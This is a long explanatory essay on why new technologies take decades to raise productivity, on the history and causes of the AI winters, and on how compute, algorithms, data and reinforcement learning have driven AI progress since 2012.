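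The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft. They could stop one machine without stopping the rest, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings with windows in the roof. But this required a new factory, and few owners would tear down an old one that still made money. Manufacturing productivity jumped in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station opened. David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the new motors.

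Steam took even longer. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that it contributed most to British productivity growth after 1850, some eighty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed another reason for the delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To use a new technology well, a company must also retrain its staff, redesign its processes and organise its data. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and ten of them stop to redesign how everyone works. Output falls to 90, so productivity appears to drop by 10%, even though the ten are making something valuable. When they finish, all 100 workers make 120 units. Productivity appears to jump by a third, but it is really 20% higher than before the project. On a graph, measured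 productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

Their correction for computers and software puts the level of American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. But the gap widened by only about 0.3% a year between those dates, while growth in output per hour fell by about 1.6 percentage points after 2004. Uncounted investment in computing therefore explains only a small part of the recent slowdown.

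The J-curve can also become an excuse, because it fits a technology that raises productivity as well as one that hasn't yet. Supporters of a disappointing technology can say for decades that it is still in the dip, unless they name in advance the investments they expect and roughly when these should raise productivity. David's account is convincing because historians can point to the actual buildings and motors.

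### Do long waves exist?

If big inventions arrive in bunches and take decades to spread, growth might rise and fall in a regular cycle. The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev proposed such a cycle in the 1920s, after finding waves of about fifty years in prices, interest rates, wages and some production figures from Britain, France, the United States and Germany since the 1780s. In *Business Cycles* (1939), Joseph Schumpeter attributed the waves to innovation. In his account, a successful entrepreneur attracts imitators, investment booms, and growth slows once the new technology is widespread.

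The best-known modern version is Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). Perez describes five revolutions: the first factories, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and cars, and computing. In each one, investors rush in and create a bubble. After it bursts, governments adapt their rules, and a long period of broader prosperity follows.

Kondratiev's data covered only two and a half waves, too few to establish a regular cycle. His method could also have created the waves. He removed a long-term trend from his series and smoothed what was left with nine-year averages. Two neighbouring averages share eight of their nine years, so they are similar, and even random numbers smoothed this way will seem to rise and fall in slow waves. Eugen Slutsky, who worked at Kondratiev's institute, demonstrated this effect in 1927. The clearest waves were in prices,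 which rose during the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War for reasons that had little to do with invention.

Later tests have mostly gone against the theory. Solomos Solomou (1987) examined growth from 1850 to 1973 and found irregular swings instead of fifty-year waves. Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel (2010) reported a cycle of 52 or 53 years in world output, but their data began in 1870 and covered fewer than three cycles. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen (2003) tested lists of major innovations and found that the innovations cluster more than chance would produce, but not at regular intervals.

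Perez's dates are irregular too. Her revolutions begin in 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971, which leaves gaps of 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. Another gap in that range would put the start of the next revolution anywhere from 2004 to 2034. Her description of how investors behave around a new technology is useful, but her dates can't be used to predict when growth will speed up.

### Institutions

Frey, in *How Progress Ends* (2025), puts more weight on who has the power to try new ideas and who can block them. Nobody knows at first which version of a technology will succeed, so it helps to have many independent funders. In Frey's example, a Soviet aircraft engineer could take a design to perhaps three or four offices, and if they all refused, the design went no further. In the United States, the investment firm Bessemer turned Google down in 1999, and Google found other backers.

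Once a technology is known to work, large organisations are better at making it cheaply. But according to Frey, they may then use their power to protect it. Medieval craft guilds kept out rival methods. Today, companies hire lobbyists, build up patents they can use in court, and sometimes buy promising competitors to close them down. Frey thinks the United States and China are both becoming more centralised, and that this is partly why growth has slowed in both.

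Fear of a foreign rival often breaks the hold of these groups. Prussia abolished its guilds after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. Public pressure can do it too, as in the United States in the late nineteenth century, when reformers won a professional civil service and the first federal antitrust law.

This explains differences between countries much better than the idea equation does, but it is less good at explaining when growth slows. Productivity growth slowed after 1973 and again after 2005 in many rich countries with different politics, which suggests a common cause. Frey answers that established companies defend themselves everywhere. That may be true, but they also did so in the 1950s, when growth was fast.

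The Claremont Review of Books objects that Frey relies on official statistics, which miss free products such as Wikipedia. Syverson had already tested in 2017 whether such products could explain the slowdown. He calculated that without the slowdown, the American economy would have been roughly $3 trillion larger in 2015, and most estimates of the internet's uncounted value were far lower. Frey's evidence on AI, however, is out of date. The review repeats his point that language models grew ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored close to zero on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on it in December 2024.

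Frey quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr on how rarely societies stay inventive for long, but Mokyr is optimistic about technology itself. In *Technopessimism Is Bunk*, Mokyr (2013) argues that science and technology advance each other. Telescopes, microscopes and vacuum pumps made the scientific revolution possible, and the science then led to better instruments. Today's researchers have gene sequencers and powerful computers, and can search nearly everything ever published almost for free. So even if people have already made the easiest discoveries, in his view technology keeps bringing harder ones within reach.

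Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell during the same decades in which scientists acquired these tools. Mokyr could still be right if the tools take as long to pay off as electric motors did, or if they improve life in ways that productivity figures don't measure.

Robert Gordon gives the main case for pessimism in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that the century after 1870 was unique because so many of its improvements could happen only once, such as giving cities clean running water and freeing women from carrying water and washing clothes by hand. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and passengers fly no faster today. Computers, in his view, changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and information, which is why the revival of 1995 to 2004 was so short. He argues that an ageing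 population, stagnating education, inequality and government debt also hold back incomes.

Gordon's history is strong, but his conclusion assumes that no future invention will matter as much as electricity did, and history can't establish that. He forecast that American output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, but it grew by about 1.8% a year between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2025. The previous revival faded after nine years, so this one would have to continue well into the 2030s to prove him wrong.

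## What caused AI's slow periods before 2012?

Researchers call the periods when AI funding and interest fell sharply AI winters. They are usually dated from 1974 to 1980 and from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, though historians disagree about how long the second lasted and whether the first happened at all. Slowdowns across a whole economy have so many possible causes that economists still argue about what caused the one that began in 1973. AI winters are easier to study because for decades the field depended on a few government agencies that kept good records.

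Most AI researchers at the time worked on symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to rules people have written. The main rival was the neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting numbers called weights.

People usually give four explanations for the winters, and each predicts something different:

- **Overpromising.** Researchers made forecasts they couldn't meet, so sponsors cut their money. Funding should then fall soon after the forecasts fail, and work should continue wherever somebody still pays for it.
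- **Limits of the methods.** Programs should work on small problems and fail on larger ones, and faster computers should hardly help.
- **Too little computing power and data.** The same methods should succeed years later, with few changes, on bigger computers with more examples.
- **Fashion.** Researchers dropped neural networks for poor reasons. The few who kept working on them should then have made progress, and more support would have brought success earlier.

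### The first winter

Early forecasts for AI were bold. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years", a forecast the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

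Machine translation lost its funding first. *Language and Machines* (1966) estimated that the American government spent almost $20 million on it between 1953 and 1965. The report came from ALPAC, a committee that the National Academy of Sciences set up to advise the sponsors. ALPAC found that after eight years of work, Georgetown University's system still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations cost more than ordinary human ones. Readers of uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations and had 29% lower comprehension. A 1954 demonstration had produced more readable English than the systems of 1964, but only because its designers had chosen simple sentences for it to translate. We would expect these results if the methods had hit a limit.

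However, the sponsors cut much more than the committee advised. ALPAC's chairman recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for basic research on language and computers, more than the government had spent on machine translation in an average year. But according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Lehmann's *Machine Translation Resurrected* adds that the National Science Foundation gave the subject no further attention until 1985.

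Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI, and he spent two months on it. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he approved of work on industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but saw little value in the robot-building that was supposed to connect them. He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion". For example, a program with ten possible actions at each step must choose among 10 billion ten-step plans, and a computer 50 times as powerful lets it plan only 1.7 steps further. Mathematicians were also finding that many central problems in AI are NP-complete, which means that every known method of solving them exactly can take explosively longer as they grow.

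Lighthill's report damaged confidence in British AI for almost a decade. But Haigh points out that the council had commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. The report is good evidence about the AI methods of 1973, but weaker evidence that their failure caused the cuts.

In the United States, the change in military funding had little to do with AI's results. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and it restricted defence money to research with a direct military use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates this restriction to 1969, while Haigh describes a 1973 law aimed at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which then became DARPA. But the National Research Council found that the agency's funding for the main AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie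 Mellon hardly fell. Officials demanded more reports and more practical results, and moved money out of robotics.

DARPA's speech recognition programme did end abruptly. The agency had spent $3 million a year on it for five years, and a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY may have exceeded the programme's goals. But nobody had agreed in advance how to test the systems, some managers concluded that the programme had failed, and DARPA cancelled the planned second phase.

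Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when it included one in eleven of the society's members. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so this growth doesn't show that laboratories kept their grants, but it is hard to reconcile with a collapse. The first winter affected machine translation, British AI and some robot builders, but probably not the field as a whole.

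### Why researchers abandoned neural networks

The best-known early neural network was the Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt built with military money in the late 1950s to recognise images. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only one layer of adjustable weights can't learn certain simple patterns.

The standard example is "exclusive or", where the network should answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1. The network multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and answers yes if the total is above a threshold *t*. It must meet four conditions:

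- With only the first input on, the answer is yes, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- With only the second on, the answer is yes, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- With both off, the answer is no, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With both on, the answer is no, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the first two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No amount of computing power or data can change this. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) collects several such results for the methods behind both winters, though it does not claim that the theorems alone caused the winters.

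A middle layer of units solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and the network outputs yes when only the first of these units is active. But the weights in between were hard to train. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls this the field's "reverse salient", the lagging part that holds back the rest.

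The proof ruled out one design, but many people took it to rule out neural networks in general. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes this reading to the growing power of symbolic AI's supporters, who controlled funding and jobs. Papert (1988) complained that the usual history made him a character in a fairy tale. But textbooks support Olazaran's account. The most widely used textbook of the late 1970s never mentioned neural networks, and a competing one from 1983 dismissed them in two sentences.

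### The second winter

The 1980s boom depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the most famous one, XCON, which initially used 480 rules to turn customers' orders into detailed plans for assembling each computer. Its user, the computer maker DEC, said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Investment in expert systems reached about $1 billion in 1985, according to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026).

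But expert systems gave unreliable answers to anything slightly outside their rules, and they could not learn, so people had to keep updating them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Other companies bought software to replace scarce specialists, then found they needed AI specialists, who were also scarce. Some systems also solved the wrong problem. Senator notes that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saved little time.

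Expert systems failed commercially because they cost too much to maintain. Hype alone doesn't doom a technology. Relational databases also began with bold claims and university start-ups, but they became standard in business.

Rapid progress in computing also hurt the AI industry by causing the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, which were expensive computers designed for AI's main programming language. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers, and these workstations soon overtook the specialised machines.

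Governments had joined the boom because Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and understand language. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States. DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing programme, to which it committed $1 billion over ten years. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

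Strategic Computing came close to testing directly whether symbolic AI only needed better hardware, because its planners assumed that existing methods would work on a large scale once computers improved. Speech recognition went well, but most other projects disappointed. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later turned to numerical supercomputing. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without the commercial success its backers had expected. A few years of better hardware can't settle the question, but Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, had much longer. Its founder, Doug Lenat, thought that after about 2,000 person-years of work it could learn the rest by reading, but it now has 30 million rules and still hasn't done so.

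The overpromising explanation has unusually good support because Drew McDermott of Yale used it to make a forecast that mostly came true, roughly on schedule. At a conference in 1984, he described a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing collapsed, Japan gave up, start-ups failed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the term AI.

Funding cuts did not start the decline, however. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, while federal money was still rising. James Hendler, whose account appears in *NLP Meets the World* (2025), partly blames the American cuts of the 1970s for the later winter. That seems doubtful if the main laboratories kept most of their money. He also argues, more convincingly, that the field got little credit for expert systems that worked in industry because AI researchers disowned them.

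### Did progress slow, or only the money?

If the winters had stopped progress, measures of what AI could do should have flattened. Speech recognition provides one of the clearest records:

| Year | System | Vocabulary | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | HARPY | about 1,000 words | quiet room, restricted subject |
| 1984 | IBM | 5,000 words | a mainframe took all night over each sentence |
| 1990 | Dragon Systems | 5,000 words | continuous speech on a personal computer |
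| 1997 | Dragon NaturallySpeaking | 23,000 words | general use on a personal computer |

Lighthill had thought that machines could learn to recognise words from many different speakers only with a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. DARPA funded little speech recognition research between 1976 and 1984, but IBM kept going. Its researchers stopped trying to teach the computer grammar and instead used statistics about which words tend to follow others. This required a huge amount of text, which they found in 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed to defend itself in antitrust cases (Haigh, *Between the Booms*, Communications of the ACM).

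Computing power also kept growing. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 19 important systems published between 1952 and 2010. Training compute rose from about 30,000 operations to 200 trillion, doubling every 21 months, which is about 50-fold growth per decade. That roughly matches Moore's law, so researchers seem to have used whatever computing power the chip industry provided. But the data include only one system every three years on average, so they could easily hide a pause of several years.

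Chess programs improved through both winters too. According to the wiki entry *Lighthill report*, Lighthill thought them no better than human amateurs. The best program was rated between 1,400 and 1,500 in the late 1960s. Another reached 2,250, a master's rating, in 1983, a gain of about 50 points a year. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

This improvement was steady because computing power grew exponentially over time, while the work a program needed grew exponentially with how far ahead it looked. A chess program that ignores clearly bad lines needs about six times the work to look one move further ahead, counting each player's turn as a move. A 50-fold increase in computing power per decade therefore adds about 2.2 moves. If each extra move is worth about 200 rating points, the program gains 440 points per decade, close to the actual gain. Growth in computing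 thus allowed slow, regular progress despite the combinatorial explosion.

Researchers also kept publishing methods that later became important. In 1974 Paul Werbos proposed that neural networks could learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, then adjusts all the weights slightly. This makes it possible to train the middle layers. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima described an ancestor of the convolutional network, which looks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. Judea Pearl's book on reasoning with probabilities came out in 1988, just as the second winter began.

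So progress continued, though it might have been faster with more money. Machine translation is the field most likely to have been harmed, because American researchers lost most of their support for two decades. In most other areas, the drop in attention and funding is much clearer than any slowdown in progress.

### Why ideas from the 1980s had to wait

Backpropagation did not attract wide attention until 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in *Nature*. Fashion probably explains much of the twelve-year delay after Werbos's 1974 work. But researchers then also had only about a hundredth of the computing power available in 1986, judging by the trend Sevilla and colleagues found, so they could have trained only very small networks.

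Fashion is a poor explanation for why neural networks remained marginal for the next quarter of a century, until the 2010s. By the mid-1990s students found them new and exciting, and the leading textbook had a chapter on them. They also succeeded commercially at recognising handwriting, which Lighthill had said seemed "completely out of reach". In 1996 the company NCR put Bell Labs' neural networks into machines that read cheques.

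Neural networks need a lot of computing because they need both size and data. A small network can't represent anything as varied as ordinary photographs, and a large one trained on few examples tends to memorise them instead of learning patterns that apply to new images. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs spent three days training a convolutional network with about 10,000 weights on 7,291 handwritten digits. AlexNet, the image-recognition system of 2012, had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. It had 6,000 times as many weights and about 165 times as many examples. Since the computing needed for training grows roughly with the product of the two, AlexNet needed at least a million times as much.

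If training compute had kept doubling every 21 months, a millionfold increase would have taken 35 years. It took 23, largely because researchers switched to graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, and training compute began to grow much faster after 2010. The photographs were another obstacle, because nobody could easily have collected and labelled a million of them before the web.

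AlexNet also used some newer training techniques, which a larger and better-funded group might have found sooner. But programmable graphics chips and very large collections of labelled photographs both date from the 2000s, so more support for neural networks would probably have brought AlexNet's success forward by a few years rather than decades.

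## Which inputs have driven AI since 2012?

Training compute for important AI systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had grown about 4.1-fold a year since then, doubling about every six months. This growth explains much of AI's progress since AlexNet, but three other inputs also contributed. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Developers collected more data and filtered it more carefully. They also improved models after pretraining, mainly by using reinforcement learning and having models reason at length before answering.

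These inputs overlap. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, for example, and better-filtered text can count either as data or as algorithmic efficiency.

### Why each fall in loss costs more than the last

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and in 2022 they published a formula for the loss, known as a scaling law:

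loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

*N* is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in the model. *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little text. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

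Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants in 2024 and got about 1.82 for *E*, 482 for *A*, 2,085 for *B*, 0.348 for *a* and 0.366 for *b*. The table uses these values for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Each row uses 100 times as much compute as the one above it.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | – |
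| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 0.40 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.96 | 0.17 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.88 | 0.08 |

Each hundredfold increase removes about 56% of the remaining loss above *E*, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before. (These losses can't be compared with OpenAI's, which are based on different text.) But a smaller fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain in ability, as OpenAI's recent results in mathematics show.

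The constants vary with the data and the training method. With those in the table, halving the loss above *E* takes about 50 times as much compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured a much slower decline in loss in their own small models (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). At that rate, halving the loss above *E* would take about 1,700 times as much compute.

Developers can also waste compute by balancing model size and text poorly. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, recommended spending most extra compute on bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but learned from only 300 billion tokens. According to Hoffmann's formula, a model with 40 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with about 40%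 less compute.

By 2024 Meta was training Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, fifty times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. The quality of the text also matters, but its effect is harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which a new, carefully filtered dataset made training ten times as efficient, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

### Where the compute came from

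The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run. All three can grow at once, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The GPT-3 figures come from a 2021 study by Patterson and colleagues. For GPT-4, Transformer cites leaked data on the chips and the length of the run, and Epoch AI estimated the total compute.

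| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.5-fold |
| Length of run | 14.8 days | about 95 days | 6.4-fold |
| Useful operations per chip per second | 25 trillion | 102 trillion | 4.2-fold |
| Total operations | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67-fold |

Longer training contributed most here, which was unusual. Epoch AI found that bigger clusters of chips had contributed most to the growth of frontier models in general since 2018. Training runs can't be lengthened this much many more times, because another 6.4-fold increase would mean a run of about 20 months, and the chips and methods would be out of date by the end.

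The chips' maximum speed rose only 2.5-fold between the two models. The rest of the 4.2-fold gain came from using about a third of that maximum instead of a fifth. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog essay, points out that using chips this fully takes a lot of clever engineering as clusters grow, yet outsiders count the result as growth in compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore miss some of what programmers achieve.

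Most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, each dollar bought about 1.7 times as many operations as it had the year before.

### How much more efficient have algorithms become?

In an early estimate, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the compute.

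*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. It fits a scaling law, in which each parameter and token becomes more valuable over time, to results from hundreds of models. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Compute itself grew about ten-million-fold, so algorithms supplied nearly 40% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

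Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They took a small modern language model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so all the tested changes since 2012 gave a 7.9-fold reduction together, rather than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate effects. Even with published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, the total was less than 100-fold.

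Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The most important change was from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, and nearly all language models since then have used it. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap was about 77-fold at the amount of compute that notable models typically used in 2017.

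Extending these trends to the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers;
- 3.7-fold from balancing model size and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended;
- 2.6-fold from all the other improvements.

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both give larger gains in larger training runs. However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. A small error in the estimate of how fast LSTMs improve with scale would greatly change the figure of 352. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but weak evidence of how large that advantage was by 2023.

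If they are right, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency depends on which older design is used for comparison. Suppose a company trains ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but would stay at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI companies mostly avoid this problem because they probably measure their progress over a few months at a time rather than against designs from a decade ago.

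Compute and algorithms are also less independent than the definition of effective compute suggests. Losing Taiwan's chip factories, for example, would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because some improvements help only in large training runs that nobody could then afford.

A newer estimate uses benchmarks instead of loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

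score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is here the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and gives 50% when *C* equals *D*. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given capability was falling. The answer was about sixfold a year.

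The gap between the estimates becomes large within a few years. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one in three years would need about 5 × 10^24 at the older rate of 2.8-fold a year, and about 5 × 10^23 at sixfold.

Part of the difference is probably that benchmark scores, unlike loss, reflect improvements made after pretraining. Companies also use large models to produce training data for small ones. The small model then looks very efficient, because nobody adds the large model's compute to its total.

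### Do algorithms now matter more than compute?

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, developed early scaling laws that favoured bigger models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Outside estimates of their training compute were typically too high.

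A training run of 10^26 operations is less than five times the size of GPT-4's. If the largest runs had kept growing 4.1-fold a year, they would have been about 70 times the size of GPT-4's after three years. The Claude models of 2026 are so much more capable than GPT-4 that a fivefold increase in compute can't explain most of the difference.

Companies that relied on compute alone also did worse than they might have hoped. In Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, judged that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was only "somewhat better" than its best rivals despite about ten times the training compute.

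But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because laboratories also need chips to test new training methods, and a model's compute total doesn't include those tests.

Kaplan's account is harder to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most efficiency gains depended on growing compute. But their study ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining, whereas many of the gains since then came from reinforcement learning.

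### The pretraining lull of 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's loss hardly moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and its rivals seemed to be struggling too. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) describes press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs, while smaller models kept catching up with big ones.

Anthropic, for example, held back its largest new model, Claude 3.5 Opus. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the model had performed well and that Anthropic was using it to improve the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This made commercial sense, since Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. Understanding AI replied that a dramatically better model would have been worth releasing even at a much higher price. That is a fair point, since OpenAI was already selling a $200-a-month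 subscription.

OpenAI released its big model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. But it scored 69% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 31% for the original GPT-4. OpenAI's Mark Chen said it met the benchmarks the company had expected. Pretraining on a larger scale still worked, but it looked poor because another method was working better.

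That method was reinforcement learning on problems with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests. A model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to repeat the steps in the successful ones. With enough training, it learns to write out long chains of reasoning, identify its mistakes and try another approach. Sholto Douglas, who worked on this at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025) that reinforcement learning in language models had "finally worked", but that this had been shown conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming so far.

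We can compare the two methods using four OpenAI models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the models' loss and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column shows capability on the scale Ho and colleagues built in 2025.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
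| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o on Anthropic's index through better pretraining. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. On the other scale, GPT-4.5's gain is also a little under half of o3's. Both scales use the same method and probably many of the same benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

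Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The article warns that the testers didn't use the same settings for every model, but different settings are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 22 points.

Part of o3's gain came from using far more compute to answer each question, as reasoning models do. This shifted some of the computing from the developer's training run to every use of the model. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the switch as comparable, on some benchmarks, to the invention of the Transformer.

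A shortage of chips made the switch to reinforcement learning more attractive. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months, and the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Reinforcement learning offered similar improvements for a tiny fraction of the compute. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which combined ordinary answers with optional reasoning, cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025).

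### Why a new input gives a burst of progress

Reinforcement learning cost little in 2024 because companies had hardly used it on language models. Each tenfold increase in the compute used for it adds about the same amount to a model's score. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its model MAI-Thinking-1 to sustain such gains over many thousands of steps.

Suppose each tenfold increase adds ten points. A company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning, then multiplies the reinforcement learning compute by ten every six months.

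| Months | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total compute | Increase in total | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – | – |
| 6 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% | 10 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% | 10 |
| 18 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% | 10 |

The company's first ten points take very little compute, but the third ten take more than five times as much as it previously used in total. Once reinforcement learning uses most of the company's compute, it can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. If that supply grows fourfold a year, reinforcement learning adds six points a year instead of twenty. The company keeps the 30 points it has gained, but it improves 70% more slowly.

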